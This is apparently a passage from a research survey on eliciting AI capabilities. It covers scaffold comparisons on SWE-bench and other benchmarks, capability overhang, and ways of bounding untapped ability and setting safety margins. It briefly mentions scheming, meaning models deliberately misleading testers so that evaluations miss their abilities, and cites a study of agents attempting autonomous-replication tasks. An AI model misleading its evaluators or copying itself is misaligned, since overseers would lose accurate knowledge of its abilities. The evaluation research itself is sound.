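None of this evidence supports the claim that no better design exists. METR compared four scaffolds, imec compared three, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared one scaffold at 35 stages of its development. If the scaffolds all reach about the same accuracy, they may be close to a limit, or they may share a weakness that nobody has noticed.

The second possibility is real. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but someone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model couldn't play them. Qwen3.5-9B is a smaller example. On the three benchmarks used for Harness-R1, it scored 44.3% with its default scaffold and only 47.5% with ReAct, which might have looked like the start of a plateau. With the trained editor, it scored 53.6%.

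METR expects to keep repeating its comparison as new models appear. The repeats will show whether known scaffolds still perform similarly, but they can't include better scaffolds that no one has built yet.

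## Can a good scaffold rescue a weak or old model?

A scaffold might help weak models most, by doing things for them that strong models do unaided. In that case, someone could bring a small open model close to the frontier without training it. A scaffold might instead help strong models most, because only they can use what it offers. Large unexpected gains would then be more likely to come from the newest models.

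### Fixing bugs: stronger models gain less

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, started from public results on SWE-bench Verified. Their baseline was mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a Bash terminal and little else. The table shows three Claude models' scores in that scaffold and the points that more elaborate scaffolds added. They identify the last scaffold only as "Tools".

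| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain from SWE-agent | 9.6 points | 4.1 | none listed |
| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | none listed |
| Gain from "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

All three scaffolds added less to Claude 4 Sonnet than to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because the stronger model left fewer failures to fix. The gain from OpenHands equals 29% of the tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in mini-SWE-agent, but only 16% of those that Claude 4 Sonnet failed, so OpenHands helped the newer model less even relative to the number of failures. For "Tools" the shares are 22% and 21%, so the smaller number of failures explains nearly all of the drop.

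Hu and colleagues took these scores from a leaderboard and couldn't control the settings. In their own experiment, they ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model ran with thinking turned off in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full-featured open-source coding agent.

Both scaffolds did better with stronger Qwen models, and OpenCode's lead shrank from 6.0 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max. If the two scaffolds gave different results on 15% of tasks, the change in the lead would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance. The trend is more believable because it agrees with the leaderboard than it would be from this experiment alone.

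In the DeepSeek series, the gain from OpenCode did not rise or fall steadily with model strength. It was small for DeepSeek-R1, which the study ranks as the weakest, and larger for the models in the middle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks.

Hu and colleagues suggest a threshold effect, in which models of middling strength gain most from a complex scaffold because weaker models can't use it reliably and stronger ones solve many tasks without it. The agents' behaviour loosely fits this account. R1 made about 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, whereas DeepSeek-V3 made more than twice as many in OpenCode. V4-Pro took half as many steps in OpenCode because it made several calls in each step, but this barely changed its score.

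R1 is a doubtful example of a model below the threshold. It is a reasoning model that wrote about 31,000 tokens per task in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 1,900 for V3, but made a similar number of tool calls. It may have lacked practice with tools rather than general ability. Without R1, the DeepSeek results would show gains that eventually shrink, as in the Qwen series.

### Open-ended tasks: stronger models gain more

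The pattern reversed on two other benchmarks that Hu and colleagues tested. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a working program that it can run but not read, and must write its own version from scratch. In GitTaskBench, it must use an existing code repository to complete a practical task. On ProgramBench, only the newest model in each series consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the weakest models in their series to benefit.

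The strongest models also gained much more on ProgramBench than on SWE-Bench Pro. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.3, compared with 2.7 and 0.6 points on SWE-Bench Pro's bug-fixing tasks. A model can therefore be above the upper threshold for one kind of task and well below it for another.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work involved. Fixing a bug follows a fairly standard routine and usually changes a few functions, and developers may have trained their models on such tasks. Rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and the agent has to decide for itself what to investigate.

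They added five features to mini-SWE-agent, separately and then together, to find out which ones helped. The table shows the clearest effects on ProgramBench, with two commercial-style scaffolds for comparison.

| Change from mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
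| Compression of old context | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All five features together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The helper agents studied the original program's behaviour, compared it with the new version and reviewed the submission. Their design includes some human knowledge of how to do the task. General-purpose helpers, with work divided by stage of software development, lowered the score.

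Compression did harm on ProgramBench, while summaries of old turns greatly improved play in ARC-AGI-3. These results are compatible because the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold would otherwise have dropped the old turns altogether, whereas the model on ProgramBench would otherwise have kept the details.

In two cases, the combined features helped Qwen3.7-Max decide how much to investigate a program it had to rebuild, although it could run the program and write code even without them. For jq, which processes data, the model ran the original 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests. With all the features, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. For calcurse, a calendar program, it stopped investigating after 3 runs in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62%. With the features, it made 45 runs and passed 75%.

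#### The strongest Claude model on GAIA

Starace's comparison of scaffolds on GAIA also shows that strong models can gain a lot from a better scaffold. Excluding the runs that the software defect ended, switching from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions from 56% to 84%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 31% to 51%. Even if we count those runs as wrong, the switch eliminated about twice as large a share of Opus's failures as of Haiku's.

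Some of Opus's gain may come from the difference in tools, and GPT-5.5 gained only 6 points from its best scaffold. Still, like ProgramBench, the result shows that a capable model can perform much worse in a plain scaffold when the task is hard.

The gains didn't close the gap between the models. Even with its best scaffold, Haiku scored lower on the harder questions than Opus did with its worst scaffold. On the easier questions, the planner-then-executor scaffold halved Haiku's score, from 46% to 23%.

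*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites another case in which a strong model depended on its scaffold. On SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of tasks (1 of 50) in OpenCode and 12% (6 of 50) in Cursor's agent. The sixfold ratio is unreliable because the counts are so small and the comparison didn't equalise computation.

### When a weak model can't use the help

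The idea that a model needs some ability before a technique can help it is older than today's agents. Davidson and colleagues describe early experiments in which solved examples in the prompt did little for the smaller versions of GPT-3, while larger versions could learn a task from them. Chain-of-thought prompting also usually helped larger models more. Some narrow tasks were exceptions. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, chain of thought improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's performance more than switching to a model 67 times its size did.

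In a 2023 study of autonomous replication, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, which were among the best models of the time. The agents were given tasks that an AI system might have to perform to acquire resources and copy itself. According to Davidson and colleagues, the agents generally managed the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system. None completed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. The study tested only four early scaffolds, so a better one might have helped.

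In 2024, a better scaffold only partly rescued GPT-4o on CORE-Bench. Gertler and colleagues report that it solved 6.7% of the hard tasks with AutoGPT and 21.5% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for the benchmark. CORE-Agent tripled the score but left nearly four-fifths of the tasks unsolved. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, reached 42% with CORE-Agent before the grading was corrected.

*Harness-Zero* gives a more recent example, a scaffold in which the same model both acts and reviews the steps. The paper compared it with an optimised scaffold made of ordinary code on a set of chemistry problems. Model review scored 1 point higher with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 1 point lower with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the four. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.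 The likely reason is that having a model review its own work doesn't add judgement that the model lacks.

#### A scaffold built for small models

A scaffold can also take decisions away from a weak model. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents such a scaffold, built for models small enough to run on a laptop. When the model marks a task as finished, the scaffold checks the files in the model's working directory and rejects this if something is missing. It also interrupts repeated actions and keeps the prompt short.

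They compared it with three open-source agents on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data, fixing a bug or writing a report. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

| Scaffold | 2B model | 4B model | 12B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| goose | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| OpenCode | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| agent-mini | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

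OpenCode was almost useless with the 2B model (2 billion weights) and nearly matched Mingbird with the 35B one. This supports the lower threshold for OpenCode. But the same 2B model did well in Mingbird, where it outscored the 12B model run in any of the other three agents. A model may therefore be too weak for one scaffold and strong enough for another, and a low score in a scaffold designed for large models is weak evidence of what a small model can do.

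With the 2B model, the 0.55 difference between Mingbird and the best alternative probably overstates how much skill the scaffold drew out. In 53 of the 54 runs with the other agents, the 2B model stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes. Most of these runs look like what METR's guidelines call spurious failures, and a small fix to the other agents might have prevented many of them. The 0.09 for agent-mini is even less informative, because Wang and Huang attribute it to a failure to connect the agent to the 35B model properly.

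They tested part of the mechanism on 18 further tasks. Turning off five of the six completion checks lowered the 2B model's score from 0.86 to 0.71. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model to check its own work didn't narrow the gap between the scaffolds, so checks run by the software seem to help more than an instruction to check. But 0.71 is still far above the 0.33 of the best alternative on those tasks, and the experiment doesn't explain that remaining difference.

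Mingbird's first place seems better established than the size of its lead. Wang and Huang wrote the scaffold, the tasks and the scoring program, and both sets of tasks reward finished files, which Mingbird is designed to require. But Mingbird came first with a second small model from another family, although goose and agent-mini swapped places, and it came first or tied for first on an outside benchmark of customer-service conversations.

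### Do the best-known rescues hold up?

Several other results seem to show a scaffold turning a weak model into a strong one. Such results are stronger evidence when the task is broad, the comparison is good and nobody changed the model's weights.

| Claimed rescue | Task | Comparison | Weights changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with LATS beats GPT-4 | Short programs | GPT-4 with a basic prompt | No |
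| GPT-4 rises from 2.7% to 28.3% | Bug reports in SWE-bench Lite | GPT-4 in an early retrieval scaffold | No |
| A 3.8-billion-weight model matches GPT-4o | Answers based on a supplied document | GPT-4o without the scaffold | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini beats GPT-5.4 | Four narrow benchmarks | GPT-5.4 without a scaffold | No |

The HumanEval result, which also supplied the compute-equivalent gain for LATS, came from a narrow task that suits the scaffold because a computer can test short programs immediately. The result also compared GPT-3.5 using a scaffold with GPT-4 working without one. GPT-4 could have used a scaffold too, and Davidson and colleagues report that Reflexion, an agent that reviews its failed attempts, significantly improved GPT-4's results on programming tests.

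Among the older examples of a scaffold rescuing a model, GPT-4's tenfold improvement on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, covers the widest range of work, since the tasks are real bug reports from many parts of large projects. Gertler and colleagues attribute the higher score, 28.3%, to CodeR, a scaffold optimised for such work. The multiple is so large because the baseline, which used retrieval, was so low. Retrieval gives a model files to read but doesn't by itself let it run the code or see whether its fix works. Even with CodeR, GPT-4 failed more than two-thirds of the tasks.

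#### The small model that matched GPT-4o

*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) reports that a model with 3.8 billion parameters scored 72.7% on 500 FACTS Grounding questions, compared with 73.5% for GPT-4o. The benchmark tests whether a model sticks to the contents of a supplied document, so the model doesn't need to know the answers. The results support the claim that the two models score within 5 points of each other, but not the narrower claim that they score within 3.

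The scaffold asks the model to look for missing or wrong information before it answers. By itself, it had no statistically significant effect on small models (p = 0.08). Fine-tuning alone also added little. The score rose by 17.7 points, from 55%, only after the company trained the model to follow the procedure and ran it with the scaffold. The improvement therefore depended on further training and doesn't show what a scaffold can do with fixed weights.

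The small model also no longer matches GPT-4o once GPT-4o gets the same kind of help. With the scaffold and no training, GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the first 100 questions. Yaron and colleagues report this as a gain of 11.8 points, which implies a starting score of 73.5%, GPT-4o's result on all 500 questions. Elsewhere they give its starting score on the first 100 as 78%, which would make the gain 7.3 points. Either way, GPT-4o finishes well ahead, although the two models' best scores come from different numbers of questions. All three authors work for the company behind the small model.

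#### Borrowed intelligence in a scaffold

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an AI system builds scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini without changing its weights or seeing the test questions. The best scaffold raised the small model's average across four benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.76 and put it above plain GPT-5.4 on each, though much of the improvement came from outside the small model.

According to *AI4AI at Test-Time*, automatic scaffolds do best where the builder can turn the reasoning into fixed program steps. An automatic scaffold got a perfect score on BigToM, which asks what characters in a story believe, because the questions have an explicit shortcut that a program can apply every time. On Hi-ToM, a similar but harder benchmark, it scored 0.80, less than a human-designed scaffold.

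The result matters for judging risk because an attacker could use a strong model once to write the scaffold, then run it with a weak, unrestricted model. But the method works only for tasks the builder can reduce to a procedure in advance, and the scaffold then does part of the reasoning that the weak model can't.

### An old model in a new scaffold

If existing models had a large overhang, an old model in a good scaffold should keep up with much newer models. SWE-bench Verified has enough published scores for a rough test. The SWE-bench maintainers run every model on their comparison list in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so differences between those scores mainly reflect the models.

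The table compares three older models in elaborate scaffolds with later models in plain ones. The numbers in brackets are the months between releases.

| Older model and its score | About 6 months later | About 12 months later | About 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024): 38.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5): 38.0% | Claude 4 Sonnet (12): 64.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 (18): 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024): 62.2% | Claude 4 Sonnet (7): 64.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 (13): 76.8% | Claude Opus 5 (21): about 97% |
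| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025): 66.4% | GPT-5 (6): about 65% | Claude Opus 4.5 (9): 76.8% | Claude Opus 5 (17): about 97% |

GPT-4o's 38.8%, which it reached in a scaffold called Agentless, and the score for Opus 4.5 come from Guo and colleagues. Starace cites the 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably the October version, as the result with high elicitation, against 33% with low. The 66.4% is the OpenHands result from Hu and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 38.0% comes from an early listing on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which also lists GPT-4o at 29.8%. GPT-5 has no exact score here, but SWE-bench (2025) found it level with Claude 4 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent. The testing company Vals AI reports results for Opus 5 by task length, and these average about 97%.

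A good scaffold kept each older model roughly level with a model released five to seven months later. The older models are 10 to 26 points behind in the next column and about 30 to 38 points behind in the last. On this benchmark, the scaffold made up for perhaps half a year of model progress, but not a full year.

The comparison favours the older models, because anyone can put the newer ones in a better scaffold too. In OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4%. If we use Claude 3.5 Sonnet's top score in Guo and colleagues' list, 53.6%, it trails by 11 points instead of 3 after seven months. But newer models may have trained on tasks like these, so the later gaps may exaggerate how far ahead they are at other work.

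#### Newer doesn't always mean better for an old model

A more basic limitation is that none of the table's three rows tests an old model in a scaffold from 2026. Agentless and the scaffolds in the second and third rows date from roughly the same period as the models.

A current scaffold might even make an old model perform worse, because designers have removed features that current models no longer need. The developers of SWE-agent later made a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* explains that they put great emphasis on tools and special interfaces in 2024, but that much of this had become unnecessary a year later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still benefited from the more elaborate scaffold, scoring 62.4% in SWE-agent and 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent.

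GPT-4o apparently needed a different kind of help. In Guo and colleagues' list, it scored 23.2% in SWE-agent, where the model decides what to do next, and 38.8% in Agentless, which has it find the fault, write a repair and check it in a fixed order. As with Mingbird, the weaker model did better when the scaffold left it fewer decisions. A fair test of an old model would therefore use a scaffold designed with today's knowledge for that model's weaknesses, and no such test appears to have been published for a frontier model from 2023 or 2024.

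METR did something close to a rerun in January 2026, when it moved its tests to different evaluation software. For Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. These results don't suggest that the older models had much untapped ability. But METR had changed the tasks as well as the software, and it wasn't trying to find the best scaffold for each old model.

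According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the earlier time horizon estimates mostly used one scaffold, METR's modular-public agent, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview. Growth in those horizons therefore mostly reflects better models. Corrections to the data can also change the comparison between old and new models. METR (2026) reports that fixing a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

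METR left some old models out of the rerun because their developers had withdrawn them. It left out others, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, because they would have needed major changes to the part of the scaffold that handles tool calls. This second group would have needed the most help from a new scaffold.

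## Can we bound what existing models could still be made to do?

A fair test of an old model in a scaffold built with today's knowledge would hint at how much ability people are overlooking in current models. Without such a test, people have to argue about this overhang from indirect evidence.

### The dispute about overhang

The worry dates back at least to GPT-4. Eight days after the model's release, Willison (2023) posted a remark by Jack Clark of Anthropic that it had a "capability overhang". Clark thought neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that everyone would find out together over the following years.

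Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the company Conjecture, argues more broadly in the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* that recent models probably have a lot of untapped ability, or overhang. He says that when GPT-3 came out, people didn't yet know most of what they now know it can do, and that companies hurry on to the next model before they have got everything out of the current one. Many safety plans call for action once a model reaches a set level in tests, but with a large overhang the model may be far past that level by the time a test detects it. Alfour also thinks people usually underestimate the overhang because they tend to assume that unknown abilities don't exist.

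One commenter replied that the gap had probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers had trained their models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which should draw out most of the easily reached ability on the kinds of task it covers. The commenter thought more could be drawn out on messy real-world tasks whose results are hard to check, and perhaps in narrow skills at which models already beat people. Very heavy run-time spending, at or above the cost of human labour, might also bring forward 6 to 12 months of progress. The commenter still thought that a decent amount of effort could make models much more useful to someone building a biological weapon, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem.

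The figure of 6 to 12 months is a personal guess, and hardly anyone has tested spending on that scale. The AI Security Institute's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, on tasks that take a person up to 12 hours. Twelve hours of skilled work at $100 an hour would cost $1,200, so matching human wages would mean doubling the average spend about seven times.

Another commenter asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. In the commenter's experience, models fail because they aren't intelligent enough, for instance when answering questions about unfamiliar code with complicated logic. Alfour answered that in three years researchers will know how to do far more with models than they do now. Failing to think of an example today is therefore weak evidence, except from people who have tried hard to get more out of models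 and failed.

A failed search shows little if nobody searched hard. But people have searched hard in some areas, above all in coding, where companies profit from improvements. Small gains there make it less likely that existing models have much untapped ability, at least for that kind of work.

One commenter objected to the whole idea of estimating the gap, arguing that present elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system. They may fail gradually, in which case the gap could already be growing. Safety cases tend to treat missed ability as either harmless or the result of scheming (a model deliberately misleading its testers), and to assume that scheming is all or nothing and that testers would notice it. On this view, a rough bound may be useful but can't provide high assurance. The commenter described the argument as new and did not hold it firmly. It gives a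 reason to expect the gap to widen at some point, but no evidence that the widening has begun or of how large it would be.

People disagree partly about what stays fixed. One participant doubted that scaffolds could add much more but took post-training more seriously, because reasoning models showed that earlier models had contained an overhang that post-training could release. People also disagree about what counts as untapped capability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI switched on two settings, which shows that a test can badly underestimate a model. But any developer could already use those settings, so this is better evidence of an elicitation gap than of an overhang.

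### Borrowing a ceiling from well-trained tasks

The commenter who thought the gap had shrunk also suggested a way to bound it. Developers train models hardest on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and maths. If a model does worse on messier work, a cautious tester can assume that it would do equally well there with better elicitation. For example, if a model can complete software tasks that take a person ten hours, but only one-hour tasks when running a small business, the tester would plan for a model that can complete ten-hour business tasks.

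One participant blamed the poor decisions that agents make in a simulated vending business, and in a project where they operate computers, largely on weak elicitation. Anthropic similarly attributed many of the mistakes a Claude model made while running a small shop to a lack of scaffolding. Other participants replied that models are worse at using graphical interfaces than at coding. The discussion couldn't settle this, but the tester doesn't need to know who is right, because the bound assumes the worse case.

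The method requires a common scale of difficulty. Human working time is the obvious choice, but an hour of programming may be harder or easier for a model than an hour of negotiation. The commenter conceded that working out the conversion isn't trivial. The bound would also be too low for any task that suits the model better than coding does, such as recalling details from thousands of scientific papers.

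Its weakest assumption is that the well-trained tasks are close to their limit. Just six months before OpenAI released o1, METR tentatively concluded that a competently fine-tuned agent is hard to improve dramatically. Maths, which a tester might well have chosen as the reference, turned out to have some of the most room to improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking scored 49 points higher on Mock AIME than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

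A bound set in the summer of 2024 would therefore have failed for anyone who could train the model. It might have held for a customer who had only prompts and a scaffold, since nobody has shown that those could have brought GPT-4o up to o1's level. Developers have done far more reinforcement learning since then, so performance on today's reference tasks may be closer to its limit. But an observer in early 2024 had similar reasons to trust the training methods available then.

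### The next generation as a ceiling

Another participant asked whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could, with maximum elicitation, match today's models. If they couldn't, the ordinary performance of the next generation is a ceiling on what anyone can get from the current one. The discussion also included a guess that the best scaffold of three years from now might help an agent no more than waiting six months for a better model.

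The published scores on SWE-bench Verified similarly suggest that a good scaffold makes up for perhaps half a year of model progress. In those comparisons, a ceiling taken from a model one year newer would have held, but one taken from a model five months newer would have been too low in one case.

On a narrow task, even the score of a model a full generation newer may be too low to use as a ceiling for an older model. GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on short programs. A newer model can also score lower than an older one in the same scaffold. On CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 got 42% and Opus 4.1 got 51%. A tester who used Opus 4.5's score as the ceiling for Opus 4.1 would have set it below what Opus 4.1 had already achieved.

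The bound also depends on the next model being better because it starts from a better base, which may not hold for reasoning training. If o1 was built from GPT-4o, as Epoch AI assumed in its calculation, then the "next generation" was the old base model with more training. The developer could then reach the ceiling with weights it already had, and could pass it with further training. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a new model was made this way.

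Newer models can also help improve older ones. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning used about 2.5% as much compute as Orca's original training. The method can't improve the largest models, because it needs a stronger model as a teacher. But stronger teachers for small open models keep appearing, so an upper bound on a small model's abilities based on this year's best teacher may be too low in two years.

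The next generation usually doesn't exist yet when someone has to decide whether to release the current one, so a tester would have to forecast the next generation's scores.

#### A forecast at two levels of elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made such a forecast and separated weak elicitation from strong. It has two steps:

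1. Fit a straight line that predicts a leading model's Elo rating from its release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score from the Elo rating.

The method was tested by repeatedly fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points. Replacing Elo with a summary of each model's results across several benchmarks gave a slightly smaller error of 8.2 points, but the method used Elo because almost every leading model had a rating. None of the six benchmarks tested agents, so the error on agent tasks could be larger.

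For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor. They limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and did not use repeated attempts or prompts written for the benchmark. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added scores from public leaderboards, where developers often use both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

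| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |

The gap between weak and strong elicitation is only 11 points on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less work into Cybench. A small gap can therefore mean that little ability remains to be found, or that nobody has looked very hard.

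These forecasts would have worked poorly as upper limits on an existing model's score. In early 2025, a tester could have set the limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the score forecast for leading models a year later in a simple scaffold. That limit would have been 54%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 62.2%. The high-elicitation forecast of 87% would have been a safe limit, but too high to rule out much.

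The low forecast was also far too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with fewer tools than the one in the study. The high forecast seems to have been somewhat too high. *Frontier Lag* cites a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model. The two scores differ by about 4 points, compared with 33 points between the forecasts, but this is only a rough guide because the scores come from different models and set-ups.

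Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the new gains from run-time computation and might be too conservative. Developers were also training models on agentic coding, which probably taught the models to do much of what scaffolds had previously done for them. The evidence from this benchmark therefore supports the commenter who thought reinforcement learning had reduced the gap. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of work, because few tasks have received as much training effort as fixing bugs in Python projects.

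### Extending a curve of score against effort

A team that keeps improving a scaffold can plot its scores over time and estimate where they will level off. One participant in the discussion applied this reasoning to METR, whose staff had worked hard to raise scores on their own tasks. The participant argued that this work raised scores less than waiting six months for developers to improve post-training would have, so the best future scaffold would probably not have changed the results drastically.

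A simple version of the calculation assumes that each week's gain is a fixed fraction of the week before. If the scores after three weeks are S₁, S₂ and S₃, and the two gains are g₁ = S₂ − S₁ and g₂ = S₃ − S₂, the scores approach the limit

S₃ + g₂² / (g₁ − g₂).

The result depends heavily on small differences in the last score, as these invented figures show:

| Scores after weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Estimated limit |
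|---|---|
| 40, 46, 49 | 52 |
| 40, 46, 50 | 58 |
| 40, 46, 51 | 76 |

On a benchmark of 50 tasks with two runs each, chance can easily move a score by 2 or 3 points, so the team would need many more runs to tell these three cases apart. More weeks of data would also help, but only if gains shrink at a constant rate. If the score instead rises by the same amount with every doubling of effort, as it did with the token budget in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the curve has no limit short of 100%.

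The horizontal axis is also hard to define. Tokens are easy to count, but a week of work by someone with a good idea isn't equivalent to a week spent adjusting prompts. The curve shows the results of one team using the methods it knows.

A new method can have a different performance curve from the one it replaces. For the verification technique in the 2023 survey, researchers first trained the verifier only on whether the final answer was correct. Later they had people mark every step of the reasoning. Davidson and colleagues report that this added about 8 points on a maths benchmark, equivalent to about 8 times the training compute. It required 800,000 labels, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds each. Generating more solutions for the old verifier would not have revealed the 8-point gain in advance.

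Reasoning training did the same on a larger scale. In METR's tests of GPT-4, success had levelled off within 500,000 tokens per task, so extending that curve would have predicted almost no gain from longer runs. Later training taught models to use long chains of thought well, and the returns to extra tokens became much larger. The old curve was probably accurate for GPT-4's existing weights, but it couldn't show what further training of the same base model would make possible.

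Lifland and colleagues tried to extend a curve over calendar time and concluded that the existing data are insufficient. They called for experiments on how well enhancements combine and for direct measurements on benchmarks relevant to dangerous abilities.

An extrapolation would be easier to trust if people could check it against the model's true limit. That limit is usually unknown, except in tests where researchers deliberately plant an ability in the model.

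### Guidelines and safety margins

Evaluators who can't establish a limit can still allow for the uncertainty. In March 2024, METR published resources for testing autonomous abilities that do this in two stages. First, the elicitation guidelines set out METR's priorities for approximating an agent's full potential and checks that the test was valid. Then a safety margin is meant to cover whatever people add later. If a model scores s and the margin is m, the tester treats the model as safe only if s + m is below the danger threshold.

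The right margin depends on whether someone can change only the scaffold or can also train the model. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, the best scaffold added 8 percentage points, or perhaps as many as 16 allowing for statistical error. A margin of 16 points would have been reasonable for a customer who could change only the scaffold. But adding 16 points to the base model's 5% gives 21%, well below the 30% that OpenAI's training achieved. METR (2024) presents the experiment as a contribution to choosing a margin, and one experiment on GPT-4 doesn't establish a margin for current models.

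METR released the collection as beta version 0.1 and described the protocol as its best guess. In its guide, METR says the protocol makes a reasonable attempt to balance safety against cost, and that large parts of it would also work for threats that don't involve autonomy. It also acknowledges weaknesses in the suite, which had few tasks, especially difficult ones, and tested general engineering and research skill more than the steps of any particular threat. The focus on general skill also affects the margin, because a few extra points of it may correspond to a large or a small increase in the danger the tester cares about.

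Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer" based on the same principle. Protective measures would start below the capability level that people currently consider hazardous, by a margin based on the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model without enhancements becomes dangerous at training compute D, and enhancements improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by E. A model trained with only D/E could then become dangerous once enhanced, so the measures should start there.

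If a single technique gives the gains typical in the survey, that point lies between a fifth and a thirtieth of D. But an attacker can combine techniques, and Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement the combination can provide. Lifland and colleagues' central guess, a factor of about 45,000, is too large to be useful here, because if a plain model became dangerous at GPT-4's level, the measures would have to start with models weaker than GPT-2.

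Davidson and colleagues also explain why a buffer may matter more for enhancements than for training. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations can afford. Some enhancements cost less than 0.01% as much as training, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000. Many more people can therefore produce an unexpected gain than can train a frontier model. The gain may be general, such as an agent that is better at every kind of task, or confined to one dangerous field, as when researchers connected a model to laboratory robots.

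The margin needed also depends on how long it has to last. If a developer retests a closed model every few months, the margin has to last only until the next test. For open weights, it has to cover everything people will do with them for as long as they remain useful. Alfour's objection is strongest for open weights. He points out that a test at release is reliable only if the evaluators are better at elicitation than the researchers of the next two, five or ten years.

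### Gains that the tests can't show

An evaluator may also lack tests that can measure everything a model can do. In May 2026 METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had then. METR calculates a horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate would fall to 50%. Once a model succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, that length is beyond any task in the suite.

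In a simplified version, let T be the length of the longest tasks, p the model's success rate on them, and β the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time a task doubles in length. The horizon is then

h = T × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β).

Take T as 16 hours and β as 0.6, and suppose the suite has ten tasks of that length.

| Successes out of ten | Calculated horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26 hours |
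| 7 | 43 hours |
| 8 | 79 hours |
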